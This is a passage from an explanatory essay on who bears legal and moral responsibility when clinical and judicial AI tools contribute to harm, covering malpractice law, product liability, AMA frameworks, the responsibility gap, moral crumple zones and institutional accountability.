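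Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who receives AI advice. The table gives their predictions for the four situations in which the patient is harmed.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Care given | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows | Standard | Not liable |
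| Standard care, right for this patient | Rejects | Non-standard | Liable |
| Non-standard care, wrong for this patient | Follows | Non-standard | Liable |
| Non-standard care, right for this patient | Rejects | Standard | Not liable |

Liability depends on whether the doctor gave standard care, whatever the software advised. Doctors therefore have a legal incentive to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange advice, but a doctor also risks little legally by ignoring a correct recommendation to do something unusual. The mock jurors in the chemotherapy experiments gave standard care less weight than this analysis suggests, so actual verdicts could differ.

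The standard can also change. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not tested her for it because doctors did not routinely test people under 40. The Supreme Court of Washington found them negligent because the test was simple and harmless and could have prevented the damage. The decision was unusual and drew heavy criticism. Still, if an AI check becomes cheap and reliable, a patient may argue that not using it was negligent.

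The standard of care is less clear for the radiologist in the opening example, who reads a mammogram as normal and then sees an alert. No general rule requires her to recall every woman the software flags. If the alert threshold is set so that most alerts are false, a reasonable radiologist will dismiss many of them after a second look, but she needs a better reason to dismiss an alert when the threshold is much stricter. A court that did not know the threshold could easily misjudge her.

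Even if a doctor was careless, the patient must show that the mistake changed the outcome. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The nine-month delay in treatment cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The patient lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Many American states would allow some compensation for the lost chance.

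The English rule can leave a large amount of harm without compensation. Suppose a careless delay raises the risk of dying from a cancer from 10% to 15%. Among 1,000 women whose diagnoses are delayed, 150 die instead of 100. The delay caused a third of the deaths, but nobody can tell which ones. For each family, the chance that the delay was to blame is one in three, which is less than the required one-half, so all 150 families lose their claims.

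### Hospitals and developers

The hospital may have made a mistake as well as the radiologist. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by choosing poor equipment or failing to maintain it. The best threshold can differ between X-ray machines, so a hospital that used the same threshold on all of them could cause missed cancers and false alarms that no radiologist could trace to the threshold.

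Claims against developers are harder in the United States, where courts disagree about whether software is a product. Even when product law applies, the maker of a medical product can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, known in law as a *learned intermediary*, instead of the patient. A doctor's final say can therefore protect the developer from some claims, especially if the instructions describe the software's limits.

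The EU has made such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the company was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal for a directive on AI and negligence, so national law still governs most claims against doctors.

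In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) set out its own framework for assigning responsibility for harm from clinical AI. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the framework as an extension of the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI.

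In an indemnification clause, one party promises to pay another's legal costs or damages. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the radiologist 20% at fault, the hospital 30% and the developer 50%. If the hospital has promised to cover the developer's share, it pays $800,000 and the developer pays nothing. The patient may still get the full amount, but the company that could have fixed the software has less reason to do so. For courts, India's draft instead requires vendors to cover harm from defects in the systems they supply.

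The AMA represents doctors, who benefit if more of the liability falls on others. Its framework is a proposal and cannot by itself change contracts or court decisions. The general approach is still sensible, because developers control the model, hospitals decide where and how to use it, and doctors make the decision about a particular patient. The AMA had taken a similar position in 2019, when it held that whoever requires doctors to use a system should be liable if that requirement prevents them from avoiding harm.

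In a separate framework earlier that month, the association held that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). This is a good principle, but it should apply to overrides too. If a hospital's records show that a certain kind of override usually harms patients, the doctor's licence is not enough reason to keep allowing it.

### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think that AI causes harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, however well a court divides the costs. Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this view in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does because they can know how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines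 or accept that some of the harm they cause will be nobody's responsibility, which he called the *responsibility gap*.

The argument does not fit the bail example well. A tool like the PSA adds up points by a published rule, so anyone can work out why a defendant got a high score. Officials chose the policy that turned the score into a recommendation, and the judge could have rejected that recommendation. Several people therefore had knowledge and control. If a needlessly jailed defendant cannot collect damages from any of them, the main reason is immunity and other legal rules, which a legislature could change.

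Mammography software is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because it learned from past scans and its developers often cannot explain why it marked a particular spot. But makers usually stop a model from learning before they sell it, so hospitals can test how it behaves. A hospital that chooses a threshold can predict roughly how many cancers the model will miss, though nobody can predict which women it will fail, so the hospital can fairly be held responsible for accepting that number.

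There may be nobody to blame when the software and a radiologist who reads the scan carefully both miss a cancer, if both usually perform as well as expected. The same thing happens when two careful radiologists miss a cancer without any software, though AI may make such cases more common. A no-fault fund could compensate the patients, but it would not make anyone blameworthy.

### The moral crumple zone

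Madeleine Elish worries about the reverse problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators found that its software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Vasquez was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost always works, which people do badly.

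A radiologist has more control than Vasquez did, because she can look at the scan again before deciding. If she dismisses an alert without looking, she is to blame. But she may have no say over the alert threshold or the number of scans she must read in an hour. If most alerts are false and she has seconds for each, the hospital can foresee that she will eventually dismiss a real cancer. Blaming her alone would make her a moral crumple zone. A doctor would also become one if blamed for missing a fault like the one in the heart-sound experiment, since only a few participants noticed it without prompting.

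The idea fits bail judges poorly because they have a great deal of control, and immunity protects them from liability for mistakes. Blame can also shift away from the judge, as Albright suggests happened in Kentucky. Australia's assessment delegates are a better example because they sign funding decisions they have no power to change.

Blame can also shift to junior staff. Wingate's explanation of the Mississippi order focused on a clerk's use of Perplexity and a missed review. The rules in England and Wales make it harder to shift blame this way. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers clerks and assistants as well as judges, and UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) quotes Lord Justice Birss on judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name. Holding judges responsible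 is fair because they can decide how their offices work.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can make things worse. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies give false reassurance, so governments adopt flawed tools they might otherwise have rejected, and agencies and vendors can blame the human when something goes wrong.

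Under American device law, human review can loosen other controls. Some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, and so is not subject to the Food and Drug Administration's device rules, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography tools remain devices. Where it applies, the law relies on doctors to catch errors, and several of the clinical experiments found that they often do not.

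Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, by showing that it is appropriate for the decision and providing evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification. For breast screening, a hospital could point to the Swedish trial, which tested radiologists and software working together, as Green asks.

In bail cases, the mid-Atlantic city would struggle to justify letting judges freely override its tool. Dane County would have more evidence for keeping its judge in charge, but would struggle to justify using the tool at all.

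Green's general claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms is too pessimistic. Hotline workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong risk scores than right ones. His proposal also leaves the old system in place until someone justifies the new one. If unaided judges are jailing many people needlessly, waiting for proof harms those defendants. A fairer rule would require evidence for the current system as well.

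### Making institutions answer in advance

A practical reply to all three critics is that a legislature, regulator or contract can assign duties to institutions before anyone uses the system. Nobody then has to search, after a harm, for someone who foresaw it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes this for medicine, with named responsibilities for designing, buying, testing, monitoring and correcting a system, and a way for patients to get an explanation and redress. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" for cases where these responsibilities are unclear or nobody carries them out, even though some law applies.

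The Epic Sepsis Model, one of Agyei's examples, shows why the duty should fall on institutions. Hundreds of American hospitals used the software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis at their hospital and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A doctor who saw a few alerts a week could not have worked this out, but the hospital could have done so from its records of all the patients.

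This reply deals with much of the responsibility gap, since a hospital or developer can accept responsibility for an error rate without foreseeing each error. It also protects the radiologist from blame for a bad threshold. In January 2026, Politico reported that Doctronic, the company that renews prescriptions in Utah, had bought malpractice insurance for its software. A patient harmed by a renewal may then have someone to claim against even though no doctor approved it.

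Monitoring is harder for small hospitals. The Swiss mammography data contained about 130 cancers among 22,673 scans. If the software's sensitivity fell from 84% to 74%, it would miss about 13 more cancers, which a careful audit would probably notice. A hospital with a tenth as many scans would have about 13 cancers and one extra miss, which could easily be due to chance. Small hospitals would therefore have to pool their results, and a regulator or the developer would have to be responsible for collecting them.

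Courts could do something similar for bail by recording the reason for every override, publishing how released defendants behaved, and making a named body responsible for changing the policy when certain kinds of override keep failing. Judges would remain immune and independent in individual cases, and courts could detect patterns of error that no single appeal could show. However, the selective labels problem would make needless detentions harder to count than crimes by released defendants.

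The state could also pay for some of the harm without blaming a judge. Germany generally compensates people who are held before trial and later acquitted, without requiring them to prove that the judge was careless. Such a scheme misses defendants who are convicted but, if released, would have come to court and committed no crime while waiting. Nobody can identify these defendants, even though they are the ones a bad detention decision most clearly harms.
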